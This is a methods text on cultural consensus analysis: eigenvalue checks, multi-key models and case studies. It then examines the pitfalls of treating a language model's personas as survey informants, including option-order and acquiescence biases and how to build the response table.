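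A different shuffle allows for this. The researcher takes one question at a time and randomly reassigns its answers among the informants, rather than reordering each informant's answers. If 160 of 200 personas agreed with a statement, 160 still agree afterwards, but usually not the same 160. If the informants share one key and are equally competent, it doesn't matter who gave which answer, so the shuffled tables should look like the original. If the real second eigenvalue is larger than in 95% of the shuffled tables, some informants' answers are correlated in a way that a single key doesn't explain. The cause could be another key or something else, such as a tendency of some informants to agree with every statement.

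Simulation also shows when the usual thresholds are too strict. Suppose 40 informants share one key but each know little of it (a competence of 0.3). The eigenvalue ratio should be only about 1.7 with 40 true-false questions, but about 7 with 200 informants and 400 questions, even though the key and the competences are the same. The smaller study would fail the check because it had too little data.

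Chance also makes informants look more different than they are. Weller had pointed out that the model's competence estimates can vary substantially even when everyone has the same competence. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) provides a test of whether the differences are real, with cutoffs for various kinds of data sets. If all 41 students had a competence of 0.5, luck on 40 true-false questions would give their estimated competences a standard deviation of about 0.14. The observed standard deviation was 0.17, so some students probably did know more than others, but luck could account for about two-thirds of the variance.

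### Too few questions

The informal model, which uses correlations, has another problem when the questionnaire is short. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each informant's average rating from that informant's ratings. The M differences must add up to zero, so any M − 1 of them determine the last. The correlation matrix therefore has rank at most M − 1, and so at most M − 1 positive eigenvalues, however many informants there are.

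The largest eigenvalue must be at least as big as the average of these M − 1, so the largest factor explains at least

1/(M − 1)

of the variance. With 40 questions this minimum is 2.6%. With five it is 25%, even for random answers. With only two questions every correlation is either 1 or −1, and a single factor explains everything. "The first factor explained 40% of the variance" is therefore a strong result for 40 questions and a weak one for five.

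The minimum applies to the share of variance but not to the eigenvalue ratio. If 200 people answer five questions at random, the four nonzero eigenvalues will all be about 50 and the ratio will be close to 1. But a short questionnaire can still inflate the ratio, because one uncontroversial question can dominate the correlations. Suppose 200 informants rate the acceptability of five actions from 1 to 7. They all give torturing someone for fun a 1, and they rate the other four actions 5, 6 or 7 at random. The average correlation between two informants is then about 0.9, the largest factor explains about 91% of the variance, the eigenvalue ratio is above 20 to 1, and no loading is negative. These answers pass every part of the customary check, although the informants agree only that torture is worse than the other actions.

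If the researcher removes the question about torture and repeats the analysis, the average correlation falls to about zero. With a short questionnaire, it is worth leaving out each question in turn to see whether the result depends on any one of them. Gatewood and Cameron recommend that about half of the questions have average ratings above the midpoint of the scale and half below, because this makes the correlations more reliable. This balance also prevents a single extreme question from standing out, but it doesn't prevent a larger set of easy questions from hiding disagreement on the hard ones.

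### Predicting the answers instead

A large eigenvalue ratio doesn't show how many of the informants' answers the key predicts correctly. To measure this directly, Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose using the estimated key and competences to predict each informant's answers, then comparing the accuracy of these predictions with that of guessing.

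A simplified version, which ignores competence, predicts every woman's answer in the Guatemalan data from the majority's answer. The predictions are wrong 10% of the time for contagion and 34% of the time for remedies. Coin tosses would be wrong 50% of the time, so the key reduces errors by 79% for contagion and 31% for remedies.

This measure also needs a baseline before 31% can be read as a sign of a partly shared key, because the majority's answer comes from the same data it has to predict. If 23 women answered by tossing coins, there would still be a majority for every disease, and predicting from it would appear to remove about 17% of the errors. The figure for remedies also averages over diseases on which the women mostly agreed and diseases on which they were evenly divided. Lacy and Snodgrass's measure is easier to interpret than the ratio, but a moderate score could still come from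 either one weakly shared key or two overlapping keys.

### Is the variation really error?

Aunger objects on more basic grounds that consensus analysis replaces a varied group of people with one idealized set of beliefs and treats their departures from it as error or personal quirks. When people differ widely, the key may describe only a few of them, and he would rather report the whole distribution of beliefs.

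He tested the method on interviews about which foods people avoid, with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The method gave significantly different keys when he varied the sample in ways he thought could easily happen in fieldwork, such as leaving out the youngest people, using only some of the questions, or coding the answers differently. Random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group produced keys that varied almost as much as the keys of different ethnic groups. He could also easily construct samples that failed the check, although the other analyses indicated a consensus.

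Some of this is ordinary sampling error, and Aunger acknowledges that parts of his procedure were irregular by the standards of consensus analysts. His results are a good reason to repeat the analysis on different subsets of informants and questions and report how much the key changes. They don't show that a key that stays stable across those subsets is an illusion.

Aunger also argues that agreement is poor evidence of a shared tradition. He cites a study by Boster and Weller in which Americans, who have no explicit system for classifying foods as "hot" or "cold", classified them about as consistently as members of a group that has one. The Americans seem to have relied on what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature. The check can detect a common pattern in the answers, but not where it came from. It can pass even when informants have no knowledge, because those who nearly always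 guess "true" also produce a single, all-positive factor.

In a later paper that Aunger quotes, Romney and his co-authors defend treating variation as error in consensus analysis. They argue that the group's answers estimate what is in a person's mind better than that person's own answers do, because averages are much more reliable than single measurements. This is reasonable if people depart from the key by accident. If a woman who prescribes a cold remedy for measles would prescribe a hot one next month, the group's answer may well predict her behaviour better than her own does. But if she would prescribe the cold remedy again, averaging discards a belief she holds. The investigator has to ask her more than once to distinguish these cases.

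## Models that allow several answer keys

The original consensus model allows only one key. When the Guatemalan women's answers about remedies failed the check, the model gave no way to tell whether the women followed several keys or none. In 2012 Batchelder and Royce Anders published a model for true-false questions that allows several keys. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) covers answers on a continuous scale, such as the position of a slider. In 2015 Anders and Batchelder published a version for ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 7. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, introduces CCTpack, a software package that fits all three models.

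These multi-key models assume that every informant belongs to exactly one group and that everyone in a group shares its answer key. The researcher chooses the number of keys, V, but doesn't assign informants to groups. The fitting procedure estimates each informant's group along with the keys, the informants' competences and the difficulty of the questions. It could divide 200 personas into two groups without using their descriptions, and the researcher could then check whether the groups match the descriptions.

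### From a key to an answer

For true-false questions, the process is as Romney and colleagues described, except that informants know or guess the answer in their own group's key. Suppose the first group's key has "true" for a question, the second group's has "false", and everyone has a competence of 0.7 and guesses "true" and "false" equally often. Members of the first group then say "true" 85% of the time, and members of the second group say it 15% of the time.

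For slider answers between 0 and 1, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder first convert each answer to log odds, log(x/(1 − x)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. On the new scale, an informant's answer to a question is

X = a(T + ε) + b.

T is the answer in the key of the informant's group, and ε is a random error that averages zero, so T + ε is the informant's private judgement. a and b describe how that informant uses the scale. When a is above 1, it pushes answers towards the ends of the scale, and when it is below 1, it pulls them together. b shifts all the answers up or down.

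The typical size of the error is E × λ, where E is specific to the informant and λ is the difficulty of the question for the informant's group. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder call E competence, although a higher E means a less competent informant. Their model was the first multi-key model in which a question could be easy for one group and hard for another.

They illustrate personal scale use with an informant who rates how dangerous it is to eat three kinds of Pacific fish after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the key, the dangers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. If the informant had a = 0.75 and b = 1.5 and made no random errors, the answers would be about 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93. This informant thinks all the fish are dangerous and differ little, but still counts as following the key perfectly.

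The informal model treated informants who rated three actions 1, 2, 3 much like those who rated them 5, 6, 7. In the multi-key model, the difference between these informants can appear in b rather than in separate keys. An investigator therefore has to look at the estimates of b as well as the keys to learn whether informants approve of an action, and not only how they rank it.

In the model for ordered categories, informants also form a private judgement on a continuous line, but report it by choosing a category. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients’ mental health scores* (van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this model to staff who rate patients in forensic psychiatric hospitals. On a five-point scale, four thresholds divide the line into categories, and the model can shift the thresholds or spread them apart for each rater. In one of the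 paper's examples, a rater with neutral thresholds is equally likely to give each of the five scores. If the thresholds are twice as far apart and slightly higher, the chance of a 2 rises to about 33% and the chance of a 3 to about 36%, while the chance of a 5 falls to 4%. Without this adjustment, a rater who avoids the ends of the scale might appear to have a different opinion of the patient.

Competence is still relative to a group's key, so when there are several keys, the same answers can mean high competence in one group and low competence in another.

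### The product rule for correlations

The central result of the multi-key models says how similar any two informants' answers should be:

correlation between i and j = (correlation of i with i's key) × (correlation of j with j's key) × (correlation between the two keys).

In the proof, the informants' errors add nothing to the covariance between the two rows of answers, because they are independent and average zero. That covariance therefore equals the covariance between the two keys. The errors do make each row more variable, which lowers each informant's correlation with their key. This correlation is the standard deviation of the key divided by the standard deviation of the informant's private judgements. Multiplying the three correlations on the right cancels the standard deviations of the keys and leaves the correlation between the two informants. Personal scale use doesn't affect the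 result, because stretching or shifting a row doesn't change its correlations.

If two informants share a key, the last term is 1 and the formula becomes Spearman's rule. If everyone correlates at 0.7 with their group's key, two members of the same group correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Members of different groups correlate at 0.245 if their keys correlate at 0.5, at zero if the keys are unrelated, and at −0.49 if the keys are exact opposites.

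We can't tell which of these situations holds from a single pair of informants. A correlation of 0.245 could also come from two people who share a key and each correlate with it at about 0.5. The evidence for separate keys comes from the eigenvalues of the whole table. In repeated simulations, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder found that the number of large eigenvalues generally matched the number of keys.

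### Choosing the number of keys

The fitting routine starts with a scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues in order of size. Eigenvalues from noise decline gradually, so the investigator looks for a few large ones followed by a sharp drop. If three eigenvalues seem large, the investigator might fit the model with two, three and four keys.

For each value of V, the software starts from broad assumptions about the unknown quantities and draws thousands of possible sets of values for them, favouring sets that make the observed answers likely. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder found that three runs of 12,000 draws were generally enough, with the first 4,000 of each run discarded. Group labels are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another, and the software must match the groups before averaging the results.

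The investigator then uses each fitted model to simulate 500 new response matrices of the same size as the real one, and plots their eigenvalues over those of the real matrix. If V is too small, the simulated curves fall below the real curve at one of the large eigenvalues. The investigator chooses the smallest V whose simulated curves reproduce the real pattern. The investigator judges the match by eye, so two researchers could disagree about a borderline case.

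Another check shows whether the model needs a separate difficulty term for each question. After removing differences in how informants use the scale, the investigator calculates how much their answers vary on each question, and then how much this variation differs between questions. If it differs more than in data simulated with equally difficult questions, the model needs difficulty terms.

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder tested the routine on simulated answers to 30 questions from three groups of 20 informants. The scree plot had three large eigenvalues. The one-key model reproduced only the largest, the two-key model reproduced the largest two, and the three-key and four-key models reproduced all three. The four-key model put nobody in its fourth group. With three keys, the software assigned all 60 informants to the correct group. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.94 to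 0.99 for the keys and scale-use numbers, 0.92 for competence and 0.84 for difficulty.

They also report that the model can recover groups of as few as six informants who answer 30 questions, or groups of 25 who answer nine. This is encouraging for a persona study, which can easily use many more informants and questions. However, the informants were simulated, and their answers followed the model exactly. In the three-group test, each group's key was also drawn independently, so the keys had little in common, whereas real groups often agree about most things.

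### Healthy living and the Senate

Choosing a model can be much harder when the keys are related, as in a survey on health beliefs. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder asked 66 people online to rate how important 30 habits are for good health, from drinking animal milk to not smoking. The one-key model failed the eigenvalue comparison. The two-key models passed it, but the one without difficulty terms failed the difficulty check, and the one with them consistently produced a second eigenvalue that was too small. The researchers chose a model with three keys and equal difficulty.

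The largest group, with 39 people, considered most habits less important than the other groups did. A group of 14 cared strongly about avoiding genetically modified food and thought less of animal products. A group of 13 also wanted to avoid genetically modified food but favoured animal products. Correlations between the keys ranged from 0.56 to 0.68.

The evidence for three groups rather than two is weak, but the evidence for more than one is much stronger. On a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, where lower is better, the one-key model got 9,044, the best two-key model 9,001 and the three-key model 8,996. Multiple groups would probably have gone undetected under the customary threshold, which accepts a single key when the eigenvalue ratio is above 3 to 1. Three groups of these sizes, with equally competent members and keys that correlated at 0.62, would produce a ratio of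 about 6 to 1, ignoring noise.

Not every dataset has multiple keys. In the same paper, 18 students estimated the probability of 30 future events, such as a major earthquake in California, and one key was enough.

Mueller and Veinott chose the number of groups differently when they analysed the US Senate votes. Their procedure assigns senators to groups at random, works out each group's most likely position on every vote, moves each senator to the best-fitting group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. They ran it for different numbers of groups and chose among the results using the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs improvements in fit against the 19 extra positions that each new group requires.

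The best solution had four groups: 30 Democrats, 39 Republicans, 15 conservative Republicans, and 16 senators who were mostly moderate Democrats. The two Republican groups differed on only three of the 19 votes and the two Democratic groups on five. The model could separate such similar keys because the senators followed them closely. Mueller and Veinott had set the chance that a senator would depart from the group's position at 5% per vote, which corresponds to a competence of 0.9. If they had allowed more dissent within groups, they might well have found only the two parties.

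### Two keys that look like one

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder acknowledge in a footnote that the number of large eigenvalues can be too low when keys are highly correlated or some groups are small. The product rule shows how serious each problem is.

In a simple example, 20 informants each have a competence of 0.7, and ten follow one key while the other ten follow another. Half of the answers in each key are "true", informants guess "true" and "false" equally often, and we ignore sampling error. Two informants' answers then correlate at 0.49 if they follow the same key and at 0.49r if they follow different keys, where r is the correlation between the keys. We also put 0.49 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, so that an informant's perfect agreement with itself doesn't count as evidence of a shared key.

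In the largest pattern, all 20 informants have the same loading, and the eigenvalue is the sum of one row: 10 × 0.49 + 10 × 0.49r = 4.9(1 + r). The other pattern separates the two groups, with positive loadings for one and negative loadings for the other, and its eigenvalue is 4.9(1 − r). For positive r, the eigenvalue ratio is therefore

(1 + r)/(1 − r).

Competence and the number of informants both cancel out. For true-false keys of this kind, r is twice the share of questions on which the keys agree, minus 1. The last column gives the competence that a one-key analysis would estimate for every informant.

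| Questions on which the keys agree | Correlation between keys | Eigenvalue ratio | Apparent competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 0.61 |
| 83% | 0.67 | 5 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 9 to 1 | 0.66 |

Two keys that agree on three-quarters of the questions therefore reach the customary threshold of 3 to 1. All the loadings are positive, and the average competence looks acceptable. On a 40-question survey, the two groups would give opposite answers to ten questions, and the votes on each of these would split ten to ten. The one-key analysis would then answer the only questions on which the groups differ according to small chance variations in the data.

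Adding difficulty terms to a one-key model could make a second key harder to notice, because the model can then explain the even splits on the ten contested questions by assuming that hardly anyone knows the answers. But if everyone were guessing, a person's answer to one contested question wouldn't help predict their answer to the next. With two keys, people who agreed on one contested question would agree on nearly all the others.

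Comparing the eigenvalues with simulated ones is a better way to detect a second key than using the fixed threshold. With 20 informants and 40 questions, the second eigenvalue of an ordinary correlation matrix would be roughly 3.3 if there were two such keys, but about 1.7 under a one-key model fitted to the same data. An investigator who follows the full routine therefore has a good chance of finding the second key, while one who checks only the ratio may not look for it.

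It also helps to repeat the analysis without the questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. In the example, this would leave only the ten contested questions, which the keys answer in opposite ways. The analysis would again find one large pattern, but half of the informants would have negative loadings, as more than half of the senators did.

### A minority that looks incompetent

An unrelated key is even easier to miss when its followers make up less than the 20% considered earlier. If two of the 20 informants follow it, again with a competence of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 18 × 0.49 = 8.82 and 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, a ratio of 9 to 1. A one-key analysis would treat these two as guessing every answer and give their votes no weight in estimating the key.

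If the minority's key correlates at 0.5 with the majority's, the ratio rises to nearly 13 to 1. The two dissenters then appear to have a competence of about 0.38, so they would look like members of the group who hadn't learned its key very well.

Simulated eigenvalues help less with such a small group. With 40 questions and unrelated keys, the second eigenvalue would be roughly 1.9, compared with about 1.6 in data from one key and two guessers. Chance could easily hide a difference this small.

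A simpler check is whether the informants with low competence agree with each other. Two people who guess match on about 20 of 40 true-false questions, give or take three, while two who share a key and each have a competence of 0.7 match on about 30. With personas, the researcher can also write more descriptions that resemble the dissenters'. If 16 more personas of that kind follow the dissenters' key, the minority becomes as large as the majority and the two unrelated keys produce equal eigenvalues.

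### Birth attendants in Bangladesh

Both problems arise in the study of childbirth bleeding in which Hruschka and colleagues found two sets of beliefs. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) report the answers in detail in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*. They asked 234 yes-or-no questions about the signs, causes and treatment of bleeding. The respondents were 98 lay women, 37 traditional birth attendants and 14 skilled attendants, including doctors, nurses and midwives.

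The test for a shared key excluded the skilled attendants. The other 135 informants passed, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.5 (5.9 in the paper's abstract), no negative loadings and an average competence of 0.59. The traditional attendants and the lay women didn't differ significantly on any question.

Adding the 14 skilled attendants to the other 135 people would probably not have changed this result. Even if the attendants' key had been completely unrelated to everyone else's, so small a group would produce a pattern only about a tenth as large as the main one, and the second factor was already nearly a fifth as large as the first without them. Their key was closely related to the others', which would make their pattern even smaller.

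The skilled attendants differed significantly from the lay women on 20 of the 234 questions (9%). None of the skilled attendants thought that malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, compared with 84% of the lay women and 78% of the traditional attendants. All of them said that a retained placenta causes it, compared with 45% of the lay women and 30% of the traditional attendants. These few questions may matter more for a mother's survival than most of the others, but an eigenvalue does not weight questions by importance.

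The true number of differences is probably higher than 20. Because Sibley and colleagues made so many comparisons, they required a p-value below about 0.00007 for each, and with 14 skilled attendants only very large differences could meet that threshold. The skilled attendants also agreed with each other more than other people did. Pairs of them gave the same answer to 78% of the questions on average, while pairs from different groups matched on 67%. After the correction for guessing, 78% corresponds to a competence of about 0.75 in the attendants' own key.

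Sibley and colleagues knew each informant's occupation, so they could find the groups without a multi-key model. A researcher studying personas knows their descriptions and can compare groups in the same way, but only for the divisions the researcher thinks of. A multi-key model can find groups that nobody expected.

The study also gives reason to doubt that an answer key predicts conduct. The researchers collected detailed accounts of what happened to 18 women who bled heavily after giving birth. Spirits came up as the cause in only one account, and families sought spiritual treatment in only two, although most lay women had endorsed both ideas in the questionnaire.

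### Letting the data set the number of groups

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) estimates the number of answer keys together with its other unknowns. It uses a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a population into groups, with no fixed limit on the number of groups.

We can picture the groups' shares as pieces broken one after another from a stick. The first break sets aside a random piece, whose length is the share of informants expected in group 1. The next break takes a random fraction of what remains for group 2, and so on. A setting called the concentration controls how large the pieces tend to be. At a concentration of 1, they average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the stick, so later groups soon become negligible. An informant is more likely to join a group if it has a large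 share or if its key fits the informant's answers well. Only groups with at least one member count towards the total. Gürkan and Suchow set an upper limit on the number of groups to keep the computation manageable.

They also changed how the model represents a key. It predicts each answer from an embedding, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a word, sentence or image, instead of estimating every answer separately. If a group thinks that kale and spinach are healthy, the model can predict the group's answer for cabbage even if nobody was asked about it. Earlier consensus models can't do this because they treat the questions as unrelated.

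Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of human judgements about jokes, risks, leaders, foods and faces. None was best described by a single key, and the average number of groups was 4.8. On held-out questions, the model explained an average of 41% of the variance in the answers, compared with 33% for a version with only one key. Predictions improved in 32 of the 40 datasets.

The model found several keys in every dataset, but the number of groups means little without their sizes and the improvement in prediction. For judgements of how old a face looks, the model found two groups, but the evenness measure that Gürkan and Suchow report implies that the smaller one held only about 0.3% of the raters. Among 149 lay people who judged food, the smaller of two groups held about 8%, or 12 people. The model divided people who rated jokes into 12 groups but predicted their ratings no better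 than the one-key version did.

The number of answer keys also depends on what else the model includes. Gürkan and Suchow's full model found six groups in ratings of leaders, each with its own key. When they gave everyone the same competence, the number rose to ten, presumably because the model needed new keys to account for people who were merely inaccurate. When they instead stopped allowing for differences in how widely people spread their answers, it fell to one. The versions differ in which variation between people they treat as disagreement, so a claim that personas have six keys would need to hold up under several reasonable versions of the model.

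Even with this method, the investigator has some influence over the number of groups. For example, Gürkan and Suchow describe a faster procedure for large datasets that starts with everyone in one group, then repeatedly assigns each informant to the key that correlates best with their answers and re-estimates the keys. An informant whose correlation with every key falls below a threshold starts a new group. A threshold of 0.6 will usually produce more groups than one of 0.3, so it is worth reporting results for a range of thresholds.

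All of these models put each informant in exactly one group. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that real people belong to overlapping cultures and may follow different norms in different situations. A multi-key model can also split a continuous range of opinion into groups. Suppose each informant's answers blend two keys, in proportions that range continuously from all of one to all of the other. The table of correlations will have two main patterns, just as it would with two separate groups, and a two-key model will divide the informants into two groups somewhere in the middle of the range.

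Plotting each informant's loadings on the two largest factors can help distinguish these cases. With two separate keys, the informants lie along two lines from the origin, with the most competent furthest out. They also fill the space between the lines if the keys are blended. Noise blurs both patterns, so a short questionnaire may not be enough to distinguish them.

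## Treating a language model's personas as informants

Anthropologists built consensus models for people who had learned something before the interview, whereas a persona consists only of a few lines of text placed before the question. The models' assumptions therefore mean something different for personas, and two of them can hold for uninteresting reasons.

Common truth holds automatically when every run has the same prompt, because the language model's favoured answers are the answer key for every run. This is true even for questions of taste, which Romney and colleagues excluded from their theory, so passing the check doesn't show that the language model has anything like a belief about the subject. When the rows come from different personas, the check tests whether the persona descriptions change the favoured answers.

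Local independence also holds, but only relative to the language model's own key. Once the prompt has fixed the probabilities, the draw in one run has no effect on the draw in another. However, all the runs use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine those probabilities, so they share the model's mistakes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the key of churchgoing farmers, and the language model's favoured answers match it on 36 of 40 questions. On each of the other four, about 160 of 200 farmer personas will give the language model's answer and 40 will give the farmers' answer. The weighted vote will then favour the wrong answer by odds of about 4¹²⁰ to 1. This is the same kind of mistake as the *Spartacus* one, which a better-informed group of students could have corrected. Sampling more personas from the same language model won't correct it here. The recovered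 key is the language model's key for that kind of prompt, and the researcher has to ask farmers to find out whether it is also theirs.

The original consensus model lets informants differ in competence and treats questions as equally difficult. Repeated runs of one prompt all have the same competence, but the questions differ in difficulty. One question may get the same answer in 99% of runs and another in only 55%. Adding descriptions of people to the prompt probably doesn't remove these differences between questions. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, put 31 World Values Survey questions to two open models, with and without a description of a real American respondent. On most questions, the description barely changed how often the models' answers matched the respondents' own, and the largest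 changes were on a few questions. Accuracy could stay similar because some answers became correct while others became incorrect, but the result suggests that personas may differ on only a few questions, which is when a second answer key is easiest to miss.

Competence now measures only how consistently the language model gives its most likely answer, which depends on settings such as temperature. In the 200-persona example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise every persona's competence from 0.6 to 0.88.

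### What a row can be

The same statistics measure different things depending on whether each row is a persona, a repeated run, a rewording of the prompt or a different language model.

| What differs between rows | What stays the same | What a second key would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Language model, wording, settings | Descriptions select different sets of answers |
| Run | Everything | One prompt can lead to different sets of answers |
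| Wording | Language model, persona, settings | The answers depend on phrasing |
| Language model | Persona, wording | The language models favour different answers |

If several of these vary at once, a second key could have any of the causes in the last column. Suppose a researcher puts 50 personas to each of two language models, whose keys agree on three-quarters of the questions, and the personas have no effect at all. The eigenvalue ratio will be about 3 to 1, and the second pattern will separate the two language models. If most of the conservative personas happened to run on one of them and most of the liberal personas on the other, the result would look like a political division. (A later section describes a consensus analysis that pools language models and wordings.)

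Repeated runs of one persona can also make its key look more common than it is, because an eigenvalue depends on the number of rows, not the number of personas. If 19 personas share a key and run once each, while a twentieth has an unrelated key and runs 19 times, the two keys will appear equally common.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures three sources of variation separately. For each language model and question, it measures the spread over ten random runs of one prompt and the spread over 30 wordings at temperature 0. It also measures the spread between language models. A researcher who needs several language models can also run every persona on all of them and analyse each model's table separately.

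*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tests whether personas still affect simulated online posts when the language model also varies. Using only the words and letter sequences in the posts, a classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. Personas therefore affect the text, but they may not differ in their opinions, since a classifier could identify a farmer just from his frequent mentions of a tractor.

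### One call or forty

The researcher can ask all 40 questions in one call to the language model or each in a fresh call. Full local independence applies across questions as well as informants. Given the answer key, a chance departure from it on one question shouldn't make a departure on the next more likely. Fresh calls guarantee this for a fixed prompt, but in a single call earlier answers affect later ones.

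This can create keys unrelated to personas. Suppose a language model, answering as the same farmer each time, is equally likely to start with a strict or a lenient answer about divorce, and then makes the other 39 answers consistent with it. In 200 runs, about 100 questionnaires will be strict and 100 lenient, so fitting a multi-key model will produce two keys for one persona. With a fresh call for each question, each answer would be strict or lenient at random, independently of the others. Fresh calls therefore show which answers the description determines, but can't show consistency that arises within a run.

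Researchers who want to predict real people's answers may prefer to ask several questions in a single call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, argue that asking each question in a fresh call wastes information, since a person's answer about the importance of religion, for example, helps predict their view of same-sex marriage. In their tests on four surveys, grouping related questions more than halved the amount of text the models had to process and generally made the predictions more accurate.

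In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 10.8 million answers about how warmly respondents feel towards various social groups. Compared with fresh calls, a single call to Llama 3.3 70B took less than half the time and brought the spread of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to that of real respondents. It hardly changed accuracy for individual respondents. Perhaps a single call adds realistic variety that comes from the run and not from the persona. That variety would be useful for imitating a poll but misleading in a test for separate keys.

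The main table for the consensus test should come from asking each persona each question in a separate call, which needn't be expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that 25 million separate answers would cost at least 11,126 dollars with GPT-6 Astra and 58,552 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, having 200 personas answer 40 questions once would cost about 4 dollars with GPT-6 Astra and 19 with Claude Fable 5, plus the cost of any written reasoning. A second table, made by asking each persona all the questions in one call and in a new random order, would show how much more consistent the answers become when they are given together.

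### How a habit becomes a key

Unbiased guessing is the assumption most likely to fail, because personas from one language model share its answering habits. A language model with no opinions might pick whichever option comes first 80% of the time. The table below gives the competence that a consensus analysis would find for its personas, depending on how the researcher orders "agree" and "disagree".

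| Order of the options | Using match counts | Using covariance |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" first on every question, for everyone | 0.6 | 0 |
| Drawn at random once for each question, then the same for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Agree" first for half of the personas, "disagree" first for the rest | Two opposed camps | 0 |
| Drawn separately for each persona and question | 0 | 0 |

Covariance removes a general tendency to say "agree", which is why Batchelder and Romney recommended it. It can't remove the false key in the second row of the table, where the habit produces "agree" on some questions and "disagree" on others in the same pattern for everyone, as a real key would. The multi-key models of Anders and colleagues, which allow for each informant's response bias, can't separate this pattern from a real key either. Only a separate draw for each persona and question turns the habit into noise.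 If half of the answers then follow the key and half follow the position, competence will appear to be 0.5, and the researcher will need more questions to find the key.

Reversed wordings need the same care. Suppose that all personas answer "agree" 90% of the time, whatever the statement. If half of the statements are reversed but every persona gets the same ones, competence estimated from match counts is still 0.8, because two "agree" answers still match. Covariance gives zero on the original answers. But if the researcher first recodes the reversed statements, so that agreeing that divorce is always wrong counts as disagreeing that it is sometimes acceptable, the habit becomes a shared pattern and the apparent competence returns to 0.8. A safer method is to write every statement in both directions, randomly choose one version of each for each persona, and then recode the answers, so that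 the habit cancels out under both measures.

The habit may be a tendency to disagree rather than agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five language models questions about legal texts, either as a neutral choice between two answers or as a yes-or-no question about one of them. In English, all five models rejected the named answer more often in the yes-or-no form. GPT-4o rejected it 2,145 times out of 3,394 in that form, compared with 1,265 times in the neutral form.

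The language models Braun tested seem to lean against whatever answer the question names. This explanation fits his counts better than his own conclusion that language models lean towards the word "no". When the question began "Do you disagree", GPT-4o had to say "yes" to reject the named answer, and it did so 1,918 times, still well above 1,265. The other four also rejected the answer more often than in the neutral form. These questions had correct answers, so the effect on opinions may differ. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some language models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Randomising the direction of each statement works in all of these cases.

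### How far order and wording move the answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how presentation affected survey answers from five leading language models of the time. They used 180 questions with four-point scales and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's full text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already found that small changes in phrasing could move answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study.

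The options offered also affect the answers. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two countries' citizens it would rather save, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Without that option, it favoured some countries over others. A forced choice can therefore produce an answer key where the language model would otherwise have answered neutrally.

Kreutner and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options left 69% of answers unchanged for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and only 8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing the question left 55%, 66% and 16% unchanged, respectively. Newer language models may well be steadier, but a researcher can easily repeat the measurement on the model in use.

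A habit produces a false answer key only if the personas share it, and they seem to. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale moved personas' average answers by about 0.20, with answers scored from 0 to 1. The shift favoured later options in every demographic subgroup. The study used a small language model, Phi-3-mini, which may explain the size of the effect. Correcting for such biases by assuming their direction won't work in general, since *GYROval* (2026) describes their size as well established but their direction as disputed.

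Two results look more reassuring. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options moved a summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tried several prompts for simulating elections and opinion surveys and found no substantial difference in performance. But both results concern aggregates, and a consensus analysis depends on individual answers, which can move in opposite directions while the aggregate stays the same.

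### Building the table

A sound response matrix for 200 personas and 40 questions would come from one version of one language model with fixed settings. Each row would contain one run of one persona, and each cell would come from a new call to the model. The software would randomize and record the order of the options and the direction of the statement for every cell. Refusals would stay blank, and two blanks wouldn't count as a match. Repeating the analysis with paraphrased questions would show whether the key stays the same when the wording changes. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that personas' answers vary systematically even between prompts with the same meaning.

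The order of the details in each persona should vary too. Suchecki and Florès acknowledge that they kept it fixed, with personal values always just before the question. This placement might have strengthened the values' influence on the answers.

The details in a persona should come from records of real people. Li, Chen and colleagues started with census data on age, sex, race and state, and had language models write more and more of each persona. The simulated voters moved steadily to the left, and with the most detailed personas, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. If a language model writes the descriptions, its biases can enter the table through the personas as well as the answers.

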